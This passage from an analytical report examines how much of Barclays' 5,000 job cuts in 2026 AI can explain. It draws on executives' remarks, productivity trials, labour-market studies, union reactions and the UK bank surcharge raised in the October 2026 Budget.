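Barclays can therefore meet its year-end target legally, but a large wave of compulsory redundancies in Britain would be hard to complete by then if the process began only on 22 October. The target is easier to meet if many of the posts are abroad, if Barclays is leaving vacancies empty, or if it began the British process earlier in the year. The bank could also be counting a post as cut once it has decided to close it and told the employee. Staff working out their notice would then still appear in the headcount on 31 December, so the fall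 in headcount by that date would understate the cuts.

British employers have a modest legal reason to finish redundancies by the end of December. From 1 January 2027, employees can claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years, so more of those selected could challenge the decision. Barclays has said nothing to suggest that this influenced its timetable, and its annual cost targets are a simpler explanation.

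The 200 investment bank cuts were due to start in the week beginning Monday 16 November, the last day on which a 45-day consultation could open and still allow dismissals by 31 December. If at least 100 of those posts were with one employer at Canary Wharf, and the process began that week with consultation, almost any delay would have pushed the departures into 2027. A smaller British group would have had until 1 December to start consultation, and posts in New York or Asia would have followed a different timetable.

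## How Barclays uses AI and what its executives said about it

Venkatakrishnan presented Barclays' targets for 2028 to investors in February 2026, eight months before the bank announced the job cuts. He told them that the bank had more than 250 AI tools and models in operation, according to *Earnings Call Transcript*. A count that high probably includes older statistical models as well as chatbots, since banks have used machine learning to detect card fraud since the 1990s. The table shows the tools he described.

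| Tool | Users | Gain Barclays reported |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant | about 90% of staff | more than 1 million hours saved in 2025 |
| GitLab, a platform for writing and releasing software | 19,000 developers | code implemented 15% faster |
| Chatbot for currency trading | traders and their clients | price quotes 75% faster |
| Assistant in the US consumer bank's app | customers | answers to queries 95% faster |
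| New credit-risk system for business lending | credit staff | none yet, as the rebuild was under way |

These are the bank's own figures, and Venkatakrishnan did not explain how Barclays had measured them. They all concern time or speed, so none directly shows how many people the bank can do without.

### The office assistant

Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts emails, summarises documents and writes up meetings. Barclays considers itself one of Copilot's largest users in financial services.

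A million hours is a small share of the working time at a bank of this size. If a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, it equals the work of roughly 625 people, or 0.7% of the staff. Divided among the roughly 84,000 people who use Copilot, it is 12 hours each per year, or about a quarter of an hour a week. The rate by the end of 2025 may have been higher, because some staff probably started using the assistant partway through the year.

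Time savings this small are hard to turn into job cuts. A team would need about 135 members to save the equivalent of one full-time job, and a manager would then have to rearrange the work so that one person could leave. Many employees will have used the saved quarter of an hour for other tasks, which may be useful to the bank but doesn't lower its wage bill.

### What changes for developers

Developers are more relevant here because they are the only occupation Cross linked to AI in October. The 19,000 who use GitLab equal about a fifth of Barclays' workforce, though some may be outside contractors.

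Developers use GitLab to store, review, test and release code. It has AI features, such as code suggestions, but much of what it does is ordinary automation, so some of the 15% gain may come from replacing older, slower tools rather than from AI.

Without a platform like GitLab or an AI assistant, a developer making a small change to a banking app, such as adding a warning before large payments, writes the code and its tests by hand, asks a colleague to check them, and often waits for another team to run more tests and release the change. GitLab can run the tests automatically as soon as the developer submits the code, and an AI assistant can draft both the code and the tests. People still have to decide what the warning should say and when customers should see it, check that the code does this, and deal with the consequences if payments stop working.

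Developers spend much of their week deciding what to build, checking code and fixing it, so releasing code 15% faster does not mean the bank needs 15% fewer developers. But the figure dates from February, and coding tools improved quickly during 2026, so the gains Cross had in mind in October may have been larger.

### Currency quotes and credit reports

The currency chatbot grew out of one of Barclays' hackathons, where employees build quick AI solutions to problems in their own work. *Earnings Call Transcript* gives the chatbot's name as "Box Bot", probably a mishearing of BARX, the bank's electronic trading platform.

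Venkatakrishnan did not describe the process, but typically a company that needs to buy $20 million with pounds messages a salesperson at the bank to ask for a currency price. The salesperson looks up a price or asks a trader for one, adds the bank's margin and replies, and the client accepts or lets the offer lapse. A chatbot can read the message, fetch the price and send the quote. If "75% faster" means a quote takes a quarter of the time, a client who used to wait a minute now waits 15 seconds. Traders would normally still handle very large or unusual orders, and they still manage the risk the bank takes on with each trade.

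The chatbot's main benefit is probably extra business, since a client who asks several banks for a price may take the first good one. It also saves the sales desk some time, but currency sales desks are small compared with a bank's operations centres.

The credit-risk project could affect more office work. When a company asks for a loan, an analyst collects its accounts, looks up what it already owes the bank, enters the figures in a model and writes a report. A credit officer then decides whether to lend. Venkatakrishnan said that Barclays' systems for this were too manual and that the bank was rebuilding them to use AI to gather and analyse the data and produce the reports. This would replace much of the analyst's routine work. The bank would still want someone to check the figures, because a missed debt could lead to a bad loan of many millions, and it would want an officer to take responsibility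 for the decision.

Barclays was still rebuilding this system in February, so it is unlikely to account for many of the jobs cut in 2026. If the system works, its effect on jobs should come later.

### Customer service

In the US consumer bank, Barclays was introducing an assistant that lets credit card customers type questions into the app in ordinary language. Previously, customers searched the menus or contacted the bank and waited for an employee. A 95% cut in response time would turn a five-minute wait into 15 seconds. The assistant was new in February, so the 95% figure probably came from tests or a limited launch. Such an assistant suits simple questions, such as when a payment is due, but a customer who disputes a charge or cannot pay will often still need a person.

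In October, Cross said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that technology inside the call centres had made staff more productive (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). If each employee also handled, for illustration, 5% more calls, the bank would need about 14% fewer people to answer the phones. The real reduction is likely to be smaller, because short, easy calls tend to disappear first.

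Cross credited these gains to technology in general, which can include tools that don't use AI, such as an app that lets customers freeze a lost card without phoning the bank. The number of employees per branch also fell by around 10% over the year, which she attributed to changes in how Barclays staffs its branches.

### What comes before AI

Venkatakrishnan has described AI as the last stage of a longer job. The bank first has to standardise its data, modernise its infrastructure and harmonise its processes. The credit report is a convenient example of why the order matters:

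1. *Data.* One system lists a borrower as "J. Smith Ltd" and another as "John Smith Limited". Software that treats them as two companies will understate what the borrower owes. Barclays needs one record for each customer, in one format.
2. *Infrastructure.* An old system may release its figures only once a day, or only to a person at a particular terminal. Moving it to modern machines lets other software read the figures at any time.
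3. *Processes.* If three departments approve loans in three different ways, the bank has to build and check three versions of any tool. With a common procedure it needs only one.
4. *AI.* The bank can now add a model that collects the figures and drafts the report, and use it in all three departments.

Barclays had made a good deal of progress on the early stages by February. It ran 89% of its applications in the cloud, up from 75% two years before. It was merging five websites for corporate clients into one and reducing the number of subledgers in its trading business, the detailed records that feed the main accounts, from 11 to 3.

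The early stages can save labour without any AI, as the subledgers show. When the same trades appear in several sets of records, finance staff have to compare the records and track down every mismatch. Having fewer sets reduces that work. Venkatakrishnan said that about three-quarters of Barclays' staff, or some 70,000 people, work on running the bank, so even a modest simplification of routine work can affect thousands of posts.

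Venkatakrishnan told analysts on 22 October that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake". The cake is the standardised data, modern systems and simpler processes. He said in the same sentence that Barclays would use AI at scale, so he wasn't dismissing it. *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays' AI push* (Chowdhury, 2026) quotes another remark that links AI to modern systems more directly: "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here."

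Barclays has not strictly followed the sequence of modernising its systems before adding AI. Copilot reached nearly all staff while that work was still under way. This was possible because the assistant works mainly with emails, documents and meetings. In credit risk, Barclays is adding AI as part of the rebuild. The sequence applies best to tools that depend on the bank's core records, which are also the tools that could take over whole tasks in operations and finance.

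### From February to October

In February Barclays' executives presented AI chiefly as a reason to invest. They planned to invest more than twice as much over the next three years as in the previous three, partly to speed up the adoption of digital technology and AI. Venkatakrishnan said that with its cloud and data platforms in place, Barclays could now deploy AI at scale, but he warned that the risks needed careful management. The bank was vaguer about results. The Independent's *Barclays to home in on AI as profit jumps* includes the comment that "it is early days" and that Barclays would have to work out how to realise its objective.

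In May, Venkatakrishnan said that AI's "fundamental impact" was coming but that he did not quite see it "yet", according to *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026), an analysis that City AM published on 3 November. Norman writes that by the autumn the tone had changed and banks' results suggested that AI was already reducing their staff.

The change may be smaller than that. Norman quotes only fragments of the May remark, and a "fundamental" impact could mean something much larger than a 5% cut in staff, such as a bank that handles most loans and complaints without people. In October, Venkatakrishnan could have believed both that AI was helping to remove some posts and that the larger impact was still to come. He told reporters that month that AI "may have a more important role to play in the future", which fits his May remark.

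In February the executives said AI would help Barclays serve customers faster and save its staff time, but in October Cross named it as a reason for employing fewer people in a particular occupation. Barclays had cut 1,000 posts in the first half of the year, so the cuts had begun by the time of the May remark or soon after it. Its executives may have become more certain about AI over the summer, or more willing to connect it with jobs once they had a number of job cuts to announce.

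### The "bulk" of the gains

Norman's case for a switch in tone also depends on a quotation that he probably wrongly applied to AI. He writes in the November analysis that Venkatakrishnan said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". If so, the chief executive named AI as the main cause of the savings, and the remark about icing makes little sense.

The reports from 22 October suggest otherwise, as none of them gives AI the largest share. Norman himself, in his article that morning, quoted Venkatakrishnan as calling the cuts "a result of the investments which we've made in technology" over a number of years. Chowdhury likewise writes that Venkatakrishnan attributed the efficiency gains to several years of investment in technology. EconoTimes describes a combination of AI, technology upgrades and process changes. These reports may all draw on the same few remarks, so they can't be treated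 as independent evidence. The results document also used the broader term "technology-enabled" reductions.

Directly after the "bulk" quotation in the November article, Norman reports Venkatakrishnan as saying that AI has an important role and may have a more important one later. That would be an odd thing to say about a technology that had already produced most of the gains. Most likely, he had just credited the bulk of them to technology investment and simpler processes, and then turned to AI as a smaller factor that might grow. If so, the "bulk" quotation is not evidence that AI caused most of the 5,000 cuts.

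Barclays' investment in technology includes AI, so some of the "bulk" may also come from AI. Venkatakrishnan also had an interest in crediting the wider technology investment. Barclays has spent years replacing its systems, and lower costs help to justify that spending to shareholders. Any rival can buy Copilot but would need years to copy modern systems and clean data, so investors may value those more.

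### Fewer developers

Cross's statement sounds stronger than Venkatakrishnan's. Mawson quotes her as saying that the actions in support functions included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". In that quote, she gives AI as a direct cause of job cuts and doesn't mention data or infrastructure.

The two statements are consistent. Cross was explaining the reduction in one occupation, while Venkatakrishnan was describing where the bank's efficiency comes from as a whole. If, for example, 1,000 of the 5,000 posts belonged to developers and AI was the only reason for cutting them, Cross would be right, but AI in software development would still account for only a fifth of the total. The statements would conflict only if developers made up most of the cuts, or if AI were also the main reason for cutting most of the other posts, and neither executive said that either was the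 case.

It also makes sense that AI would affect developers first, because their work is already digital and they can test much of what an AI tool produces within minutes. A clerk who has to combine figures from several old systems gets less help from AI until the bank has sorted out its data. If the work has to happen in the order Venkatakrishnan describes, Barclays could apply AI early in areas such as software development.

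Other causes could contribute to the fall in developer posts. Moving applications to the cloud takes a lot of programming, and Barclays had moved 89% of them by February, so it may need fewer people for that task. However, the bank's plan to double its investment would normally mean more projects and therefore more developers. If Barclays is building more software with fewer developers, AI is a plausible reason. But the extra money could also go to outside suppliers, software licences and computing power, in which case some of the work has moved to other companies.

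## How much of the reduction AI can explain

Barclays has not said how many of the 5,000 posts it is cutting because of AI. Human Resources Director, citing the BBC, reports that Venkatakrishnan told reporters AI did not account for all of them. Cross's remark about developers implies that it accounts for some.

### What the number would mean

The natural way to measure AI's effect is to take the number of posts Barclays would have at the end of 2026 if it had never adopted AI, and subtract the number it actually has. The result can differ a good deal from the number of posts cut in departments that use AI. The table shows three versions of a hypothetical department that starts the year with 1,000 developers.

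| Situation | Year-end staff without AI | Year-end staff with AI | Posts cut | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A big project was ending anyway | 950 | 850 | 150 | 100 |
| The department was due to grow | 1,050 | 900 | 100 | 150 |
| Managers had already decided on the cut | 900 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

In the growing department, AI's effect is larger than the cut because it includes 50 people the bank would otherwise have hired. The announced 5,000 doesn't include jobs that were never created.

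The effect of AI is even harder to separate from that of the work that prepares for it, which Venkatakrishnan called the cake. Suppose that cleaning up a department's data would cut 200 posts by itself, that AI would cut none while the data is a mess, and that the two together cut 500. Without AI the bank would cut 300 fewer posts, and without the clean data it would cut 500 fewer. Those effects add up to 800, although only 500 posts have gone. Economists sometimes divide the 500 cuts by averaging each change's added effect over the possible orders in which the changes could arrive (the Shapley value), which here credits 150 to AI and 350 to the data. Another convention for sharing credit would give a different answer.

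Company accounts can't show how much of the reduction AI explains, because they record wages, redundancy pay and software bills, not how many staff the bank would have needed without AI. Employers give their reasons for redundancies on the HR1 form, where one option is new technology, but that option covers a new payments system as well as a chatbot.

Barclays could produce a rough estimate internally by giving an AI tool to some teams at random, making the others wait a year, and comparing how many people each group needed. It is too late for a clean test of Copilot because about 90% of staff have it.

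### How AI can lead to a cut

The bank may cut posts because AI already does part of the work and fewer people can handle the rest, or because managers expect AI to do the work soon. It may also cut posts elsewhere to pay for AI. Public counts often combine these reasons. The Layoffs.fyi AI tracker lists 93,217 affected employees, and Mawson notes that it includes cuts that fund AI investment and cuts by companies whose markets AI has disrupted.

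Barclays' statements support the first explanation for developers, since Cross described AI's effect on their productivity in the present tense. Her comments on call centres support it less strongly, because she credited technology in general.

There is little sign that Barclays cut jobs purely because it expects AI to do the work later. The results document, as Prokerala quotes it, refers to "expected technology-enabled FTE reductions", but "expected" describes the reductions, and the technology may already be in place. Venkatakrishnan's view that the infrastructure has to come first is also a reason not to cut posts before the tools work. Some of the bank's AI is still being tested, however. Ingham reports that Barclays is one of eight firms in the second round of a live-testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, which began in April and is due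 to finish at the end of the year. If the bank has already cut posts that it can do without only if the tests succeed, it has acted on a forecast.

The same document partly supports the funding explanation. It describes the reductions as "creating capacity for further investment in the business", and AI is one of the things Barclays plans to invest in. But Barclays also invests in branches, ordinary software and lending, and has not said how much goes to AI. It is also doubtful whether cuts made to fund AI should count towards AI's share of the reduction. Barclays had promised shareholders lower costs and higher returns, so without AI it might have cut the same posts and spent the money on something else.

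If AI had not let a bank with a fixed savings target manage with fewer developers, the bank might have closed more branches or pushed suppliers harder for lower prices. AI would then have affected which jobs were cut more than how many. But Barclays' executives already expected AI to help when the bank set its 2026–2028 targets in February, and it might have promised less without AI.

### The 2023 cuts as a comparison

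Barclays also cut about 5,000 jobs in 2023, when generative AI can have played very little part. Microsoft did not put the office version of Copilot on general sale to large companies until November of that year.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts cut | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Business conditions | pressure on savings margins, weak investment bank | rising profit, weak bond trading |
| Reasons the bank gave | fewer layers of management, better technology and automation | technology investment, simpler processes, AI |
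| Jobs mentioned | back-office roles at the internal service company | support functions, including developers |

The reasons in the 2023 column relate to only 900 British jobs and may not hold for all 5,000. The column's detail about back-office roles comes from a plan that top managers were still reviewing when Fortune reported it.

Even so, Barclays had previously cut 5,000 posts in a year without generative AI, apparently from similar departments, and had given a similar explanation that did not mention AI. This is good evidence that a cut of this size can happen without AI.

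AI may still account for some of the 2026 cuts. Barclays was under more pressure in 2023, when its shares fell by as much as 8% on the morning it warned of restructuring, according to Cyprus Mail. Managers under that pressure cut posts they would keep in a better year. A bank also can't remove the same layer of management twice, so Barclays may have needed new methods to find another 5,000 posts to cut. But it still had about 93,000 staff at the end of 2025, so it must have hired people since the earlier round or acquired them with businesses such as Tesco's bank. Some of those posts may have been easy to merge without new methods.

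The mention of developers is the clearest difference, since nothing in the reports of the 2023 round singled them out.

### Trials with software developers

Controlled trials can show whether AI makes developers more productive, because they assign the tool at random. The largest is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), which pooled experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large American company. Some of the 4,867 developers received GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, measured by the batches of code they submitted, and less experienced developers gained more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

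A smaller trial had the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation METR, recruited 16 experienced developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. A bank that measures its gains by asking staff could therefore overestimate them.

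METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

Cui and colleagues studied the employers most like Barclays, large companies with thousands of developers. But the tools in their trials date from 2022 and 2023 and could do little more than complete a passage of code, whereas those on sale by autumn 2026 could carry out whole tasks. The trials may therefore understate what AI can now do with code. They may also overstate what a bank gains from it, because banks have controls that slow development. For example, developers need approvals before they change a payments system, and AI doesn't shorten that wait.

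If each developer produces a fraction *g* more software and the bank wants a fraction *d* more, the number of developers it needs is multiplied by (1 + *d*) / (1 + *g*). The table applies this formula to the middle and the two ends of the estimate by Cui and colleagues.

| Extra software the bank wants | Productivity +6% | Productivity +26% | Productivity +46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6% | −21% | −32% |
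| 10% | +4% | −13% | −25% |
| 26% | +19% | no change | −14% |

For the 19,000 developers on Barclays' coding platform, a fall of 13% would be about 2,500 people and a fall of 21% about 4,000, which is more than the number of support posts likely to be among the 5,000. The "None" row is the least realistic, because Barclays plans to more than double its investment and so surely wants more software. Nobody outside the bank knows which of the other rows is closest. The trials make Cross's explanation plausible, but they can't show how many of the job cuts AI explains.

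### Payroll and vacancy studies

Studies of whole labour markets are more relevant to the question because they count jobs. Their weakness is that AI did not affect firms or occupations at random.

*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, King's College London, 2025) compared British firms whose staff do work that language models can help with and firms whose staff mostly do not. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment at the highly exposed firms fell by about 4.5% relative to the others, and junior positions fell by 5.8%.

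A 4.5% reduction at Barclays would be about 4,200 posts. Its closeness to 5,000 means very little, because the 4.5% built up over several years, while Barclays is cutting 5,000 posts in one year, many of them outside Britain. The comparison between firms may also have picked up some of the effect of the steep rise in interest rates from 2022, which hurt technology and professional firms that happen to be highly exposed to AI.

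In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a narrower effect, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. Software developers and customer service staff were among those affected. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If Barclays follows this pattern, AI would reduce its headcount mainly by leading it to hire fewer graduates, and would cause few of its redundancies.

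Danish data suggest a much smaller effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official data on pay and hours. It covered 11 occupations, including software developers, office clerks, customer support staff and financial advisers, which makes the sample unusually close to a bank's workforce. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out all but very small effects. However, the data stop in 2024, and firms may take years to reorganise around a new tool.

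Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, which at Barclays would be about 650 posts. That average covers builders, shops and factories as well as banks, so the reduction at a large bank could easily be several times as large.

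In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, Mawson reports, but a year later only 14% said it had. Two-thirds saw little or no change, yet 39% now expected a reduction in the year ahead. Barclays could well be among the 14%, but the survey counts companies, so a firm that lost ten posts to AI counts the same as one that lost thousands.

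### AI washing

Executives can have good reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Doing so makes the cuts sound like progress rather than the result of a mistake, even when they follow weak trading or years of excessive hiring. A company's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of why it cut jobs.

The most quoted figures are based on the reasons employers give for job cuts. The US firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks redundancy announcements, found that employers cited AI for 120,136 of the 573,195 job cuts they announced between January and September 2026, or 21%. In September alone, they cited it for 3,961 of 43,281, or 9%, according to Mawson's article. The nine-month share is high partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 946,426 cuts in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director, and 120,136 would have been 13% of that total.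 If employers exaggerate the part AI plays, the figures for AI-related cuts are too high.

Surveys of executives suggest that many companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports a survey of about 1,000 executives. Some 60% said they had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The 60% is far above McKinsey's 14%, which shows how much such results depend on the wording of the questions and on who answers them.

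Rehiring is a more practical check. If a company has to refill a post within months, AI was not doing the work. The outplacement firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026, and more than half said their organisations had rehired for eliminated roles within six months, Human Resources Director reports. Careerminds sells services to companies making redundancies, and the answers don't show how many posts came back. But the same test will work for Barclays, and a sharp rise in its advertisements for developers in spring 2027 would cast doubt on Cross's explanation.

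Barclays' chief executive made a point of playing AI down, which makes the bank an unlikely case of AI washing, or passing off ordinary cost cuts as the result of AI. Unite's general secretary nonetheless accused the bank of using AI as an excuse.

A bank also has reasons to understate AI's role. Staff may not help to improve a tool that they think will take their jobs, and politicians take an interest in banks that replace people with software. In April, according to Ingham, Vim Maru, who runs Barclays UK, compared AI with cash machines and said the bank had redeployed staff rather than making them redundant after the machines arrived. Executives who took that position in April had some reason to play down AI's role in October.

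### A large share or a small one

The argument that AI explains a large share of the cuts is based on which jobs are going and when. Developers and call-centre staff are among the occupations where studies find AI has the biggest effects. The cuts sped up sharply in the second half of 2026, as coding tools were improving. Barclays was also making good profits, so it was not acting in distress. Reuters interpreted the cuts in much the same way in a report carried by Business Standard.

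Most of this has another explanation. Banks usually look for savings in support functions, and Barclays apparently did so in 2023. The timing also fits the bank's savings plan. By October the original three-year plan had "one quarter to go", Venkatakrishnan said in a statement quoted by Prokerala, and in July the bank had signalled further cost actions. Return on tangible equity was 11.7% in the third quarter, below the 12% Barclays had promised for the year, though the average since January was comfortably above that at 13.8%. The fall in the number of developers is harder to explain without AI, but nobody has said how large it is.

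The best evidence that AI explains only a small share of the reduction is that Venkatakrishnan himself attributes most of the gain to years of work on data, systems and processes. Analysts who follow the bank took a similar view. Will Howlett of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot said that heavy technology spending was starting to reduce headcounts, and Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell said that banks had yet to make big moves towards using AI widely, according to *Human Resources Director*. The only total Barclays has published for time saved, the million hours from Copilot, is also small for a bank of its size.

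But the million hours cover only one office assistant in the year before the cuts, and exclude any time saved by coding tools. Mould's remark is about banks in general, while Barclays has its assistant on nearly every desk. Venkatakrishnan's account also allows for a sizeable effect, since in his example of the department with messy data, AI accounted for 300 of the 500 posts once the groundwork was done.

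One sum helps to show what a majority share would require. Suppose that every developer post in the 5,000 is going because of AI, which is generous. For AI to explain half the total, it would also have to account for this much of everything else:

| Developer posts cut | Posts still needed to reach 2,500 | Share of all other cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 17% |

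Human Resources Director, citing the bank's slides, applies the 60% for support functions to the second-half cuts alone, which would make about 2,400 posts. Those also have to cover operations, finance and human resources, so 2,000 developer posts would be a large share. If developers accounted for 1,000 or fewer, AI would have to be the deciding factor in well over a third of the remaining cuts, including those in branches, which Cross attributed to staffing changes. Nothing Barclays has published suggests that it was.

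AI therefore probably explains a minority of the 5,000 posts. The evidence does not support a numerical range, because it lacks the two most important figures, the number of developer posts and the number of posts Barclays would have cut without AI. Both a few hundred posts and well over a thousand would be consistent with everything the executives said.

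## How unions and politicians responded

The trade union Unite condemned the 5,000 cuts within hours. Six days later the government doubled an extra tax on bank profits. The increase came out of an older, separate argument about how much tax banks should pay, and the Treasury said the money would fund help with energy bills.

### Unite's complaint

Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, said Barclays was "using AI as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering ...", according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). She called the bank's approach short-sighted and wants employers to improve workers' skills so that staff can keep their jobs as technology changes the workplace, according to 凤凰网's *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026). The union said it was in urgent and frank talks with Barclays.

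Graham's accusation and her demand don't fit together perfectly. If AI were only a pretext, the work would still be there and staff would need no retraining to do it. She probably means that even where AI does change a job, Barclays could train the person for a different one and is choosing not to. On that reading, her complaint holds however many of the cuts AI explains, as long as the bank has other work for these people.

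The word "excuse" fits the developer posts best, since those are the only cuts that Cross tied directly to AI.

Unite made similar demands in 2023, when Barclays did not cite AI as a reason for its job cuts. The union urged Barclays to avoid all compulsory redundancies and redeploy staff, according to City AM's *Barclays planning 900 layoffs in Britain to cut costs, union claims*, and Graham accused the bank of cutting jobs to boost its profits. The union seems to object mainly to a very profitable bank dismissing people at all.

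An older round, in the early 2010s, gives some idea of what Unite can win. Barclays was cutting 1,700 jobs, and a union statement in PoliticsHome's *1700 job cuts at barclays is a colossal mistake says unite* lists what the bank had already agreed to:

- a register for people willing to take voluntary redundancy
- training grants for staff who were leaving
- compensation for staff who volunteered to work shorter hours

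Shorter hours would also count towards the 2026 target, because Barclays measures it in full-time equivalents. If five people each drop from five days a week to four, the bank has cut one post without anyone leaving. Graham now wants a bigger concession than the training grants, because they prepared people for jobs elsewhere, while retraining people to stay requires the bank to have vacancies for them.

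Staff outside the talks have little information about the cuts. Barclays has a large campus in Glasgow, for example, and DIGIT notes that the effect on the bank's Scottish workforce is unclear.

### Barclays' reply

A Barclays spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the bank was "building the workforce and skills needed to deliver our strategy" (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*). This doesn't answer Graham, because a bank could build skills either by training its existing staff or by dismissing them and hiring people who already have the skills.

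The bank was slightly more specific in 2023, when it promised to support affected staff. But "support" could mean anything from a new job to help writing a CV. Vim Maru, the head of Barclays UK, went further in April 2026 when he said the bank had redeployed staff after cash machines arrived. Unite can reasonably ask Barclays to do the same this time. Barclays has not published the figures that would show whether it has, which are the number of affected employees who moved to another job at the bank and the number who left through compulsory redundancy.

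### The bonus pool

Unions had been criticising Barclays over pay and profits since the summer. The bank set aside £1.3 billion for staff bonuses in the first half of 2026, up from £1 billion a year earlier, according to Morning Star's *‘Tax big banks to end food banks’*.

If an average post costs £90,000 a year, one of the assumptions used earlier for the savings, the £300 million increase in the bonus pool would pay for about 3,300 of the 5,000 posts for a year. Barclays might not have been able to keep those posts by holding bonuses flat, because bonuses are easier to cut than salaries and much of the pool at a bank like Barclays goes to investment bankers whom rivals would like to hire. The comparison is better evidence that Barclays could afford to retrain people.

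### The campaign for a higher bank tax

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which Unite and most other large British unions belong, wants the government to raise the bank surcharge, which applies only to British profits above an allowance for each banking group. *Amendments to the surcharge on banking companies* (2021) set out the government's cut in the surcharge from 8% to 3% from April 2023. The main rate of corporation tax rose from 19% to 25% in the same month, so the combined rate on bank profits rose from 27% to 28%.

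The case that the TUC (2025) makes goes back to quantitative easing, the Bank of England's purchases of government bonds after the financial crisis and during the pandemic. It works in four steps:

1. The Bank of England bought bonds with newly created money, which ended up as deposits that commercial banks hold with it.
2. It pays interest on those deposits. At a rate of 4%, a commercial bank earns £40 million a year on every £1 billion.
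3. When interest rates rose from late 2021, these payments rose too, although the commercial banks had done nothing to earn them.
4. The Bank of England was now paying out more than its bonds brought in, and the Treasury covers its losses.

The campaign group Positive Money and the think tank IPPR proposed taxing that interest directly. The TUC prefers the surcharge because it is easier for the public to understand and a bank automatically pays less when its profits fall. But a surcharge also taxes profits unrelated to quantitative easing, such as those from advising on mergers.

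Reports differ on the bank surcharge rate the TUC wants. *Barclays profit up 31% to £3.3bn as TUC demands 35% bank surcharge* (Young, 2026) gives 35%. Three months later, on the eve of the Budget, *UK Bank Tax Debate Puts TUC’s £9 Billion Revenue Estimate Before Budget* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a return to 8%. The lower figure may have been a fallback, though the gap is large.

The surcharge raised £1.2 billion in 2025–26 at a rate of 3%, so each percentage point brings in about £0.4 billion a year. The table uses that figure and assumes profits stay the same.

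| Surcharge | Where the rate comes from | Surcharge plus corporation tax | Extra revenue a year, compared with 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | in force since April 2023 | 28% | none |
| 6% | the October 2026 Budget | 31% | £1.2bn |
| 8% | the rate before April 2023 | 33% | £2.0bn |
| 35% | the TUC demand of July 2026 | 60% | £12.8bn |

On these figures, the TUC's £9 billion estimate for an 8% surcharge must cover four or five years. The last row is the least reliable, because banks taxed at a combined rate of 60% would try hard to record their profits in other countries.

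Campaigners also pointed to the four largest British banks' pre-tax profits, which rose 21% from a year earlier to £29.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *UK Bank Windfall Tax Calls Mount*). That figure overstates how much profit the surcharge could tax, because HSBC, the largest of the four, earns most of its profit in Asia, where the surcharge does not apply. Surcharge receipts of £1.2 billion at a 3% rate imply about £40 billion of taxable profit a year across all banks in the country, while the big four alone would earn £58 billion at their half-year pace.

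### What the Budget did

Chancellor John Healey presented the first Budget of Andy Burnham's government on 28 October. It raises the bank corporation tax surcharge from 3% to 6% from 1 January 2027 to 31 March 2028, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). The increase should bring in £1.475 billion, the last £220 million of it after the higher rate has ended, according to Budget tables cited in EconoTimes' *U.K. to Double Bank Corporation Tax Surcharge to 6% for 15 Months* (2026).

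The Treasury says the surcharge will pay for a £100 energy payment to up to 20 million households in England, similar help in the rest of the UK, and a longer VAT cut on electricity. But if all 20 million households get the payment, that alone will cost £2 billion, and the surcharge will cover less than three-quarters of it. Healey was more careful when he told Parliament, "I am looking to our banks to help fund breathing space for British families" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UK raises bank taxes to fund energy relief for households*).

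The timing also suggests that the Barclays announcement had little influence on the decision. Banks had lobbied against a rise for months, and shares in Barclays and Lloyds jumped on the morning of the Budget after reports that the increase would be smaller than expected (Norman, 2026, *Barclays and Lloyds shares surge*). Ministers could have chosen the 8% that the industry feared if they had wanted to punish Barclays for the cuts.

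Positive Money welcomed the increase in *Big win in Budget 2026* (2026) and urged Healey to go further. The increase was a partial success at best for the TUC, because it is due to expire and 6% is below both rates reported as the TUC's demand.

### The banks' objections

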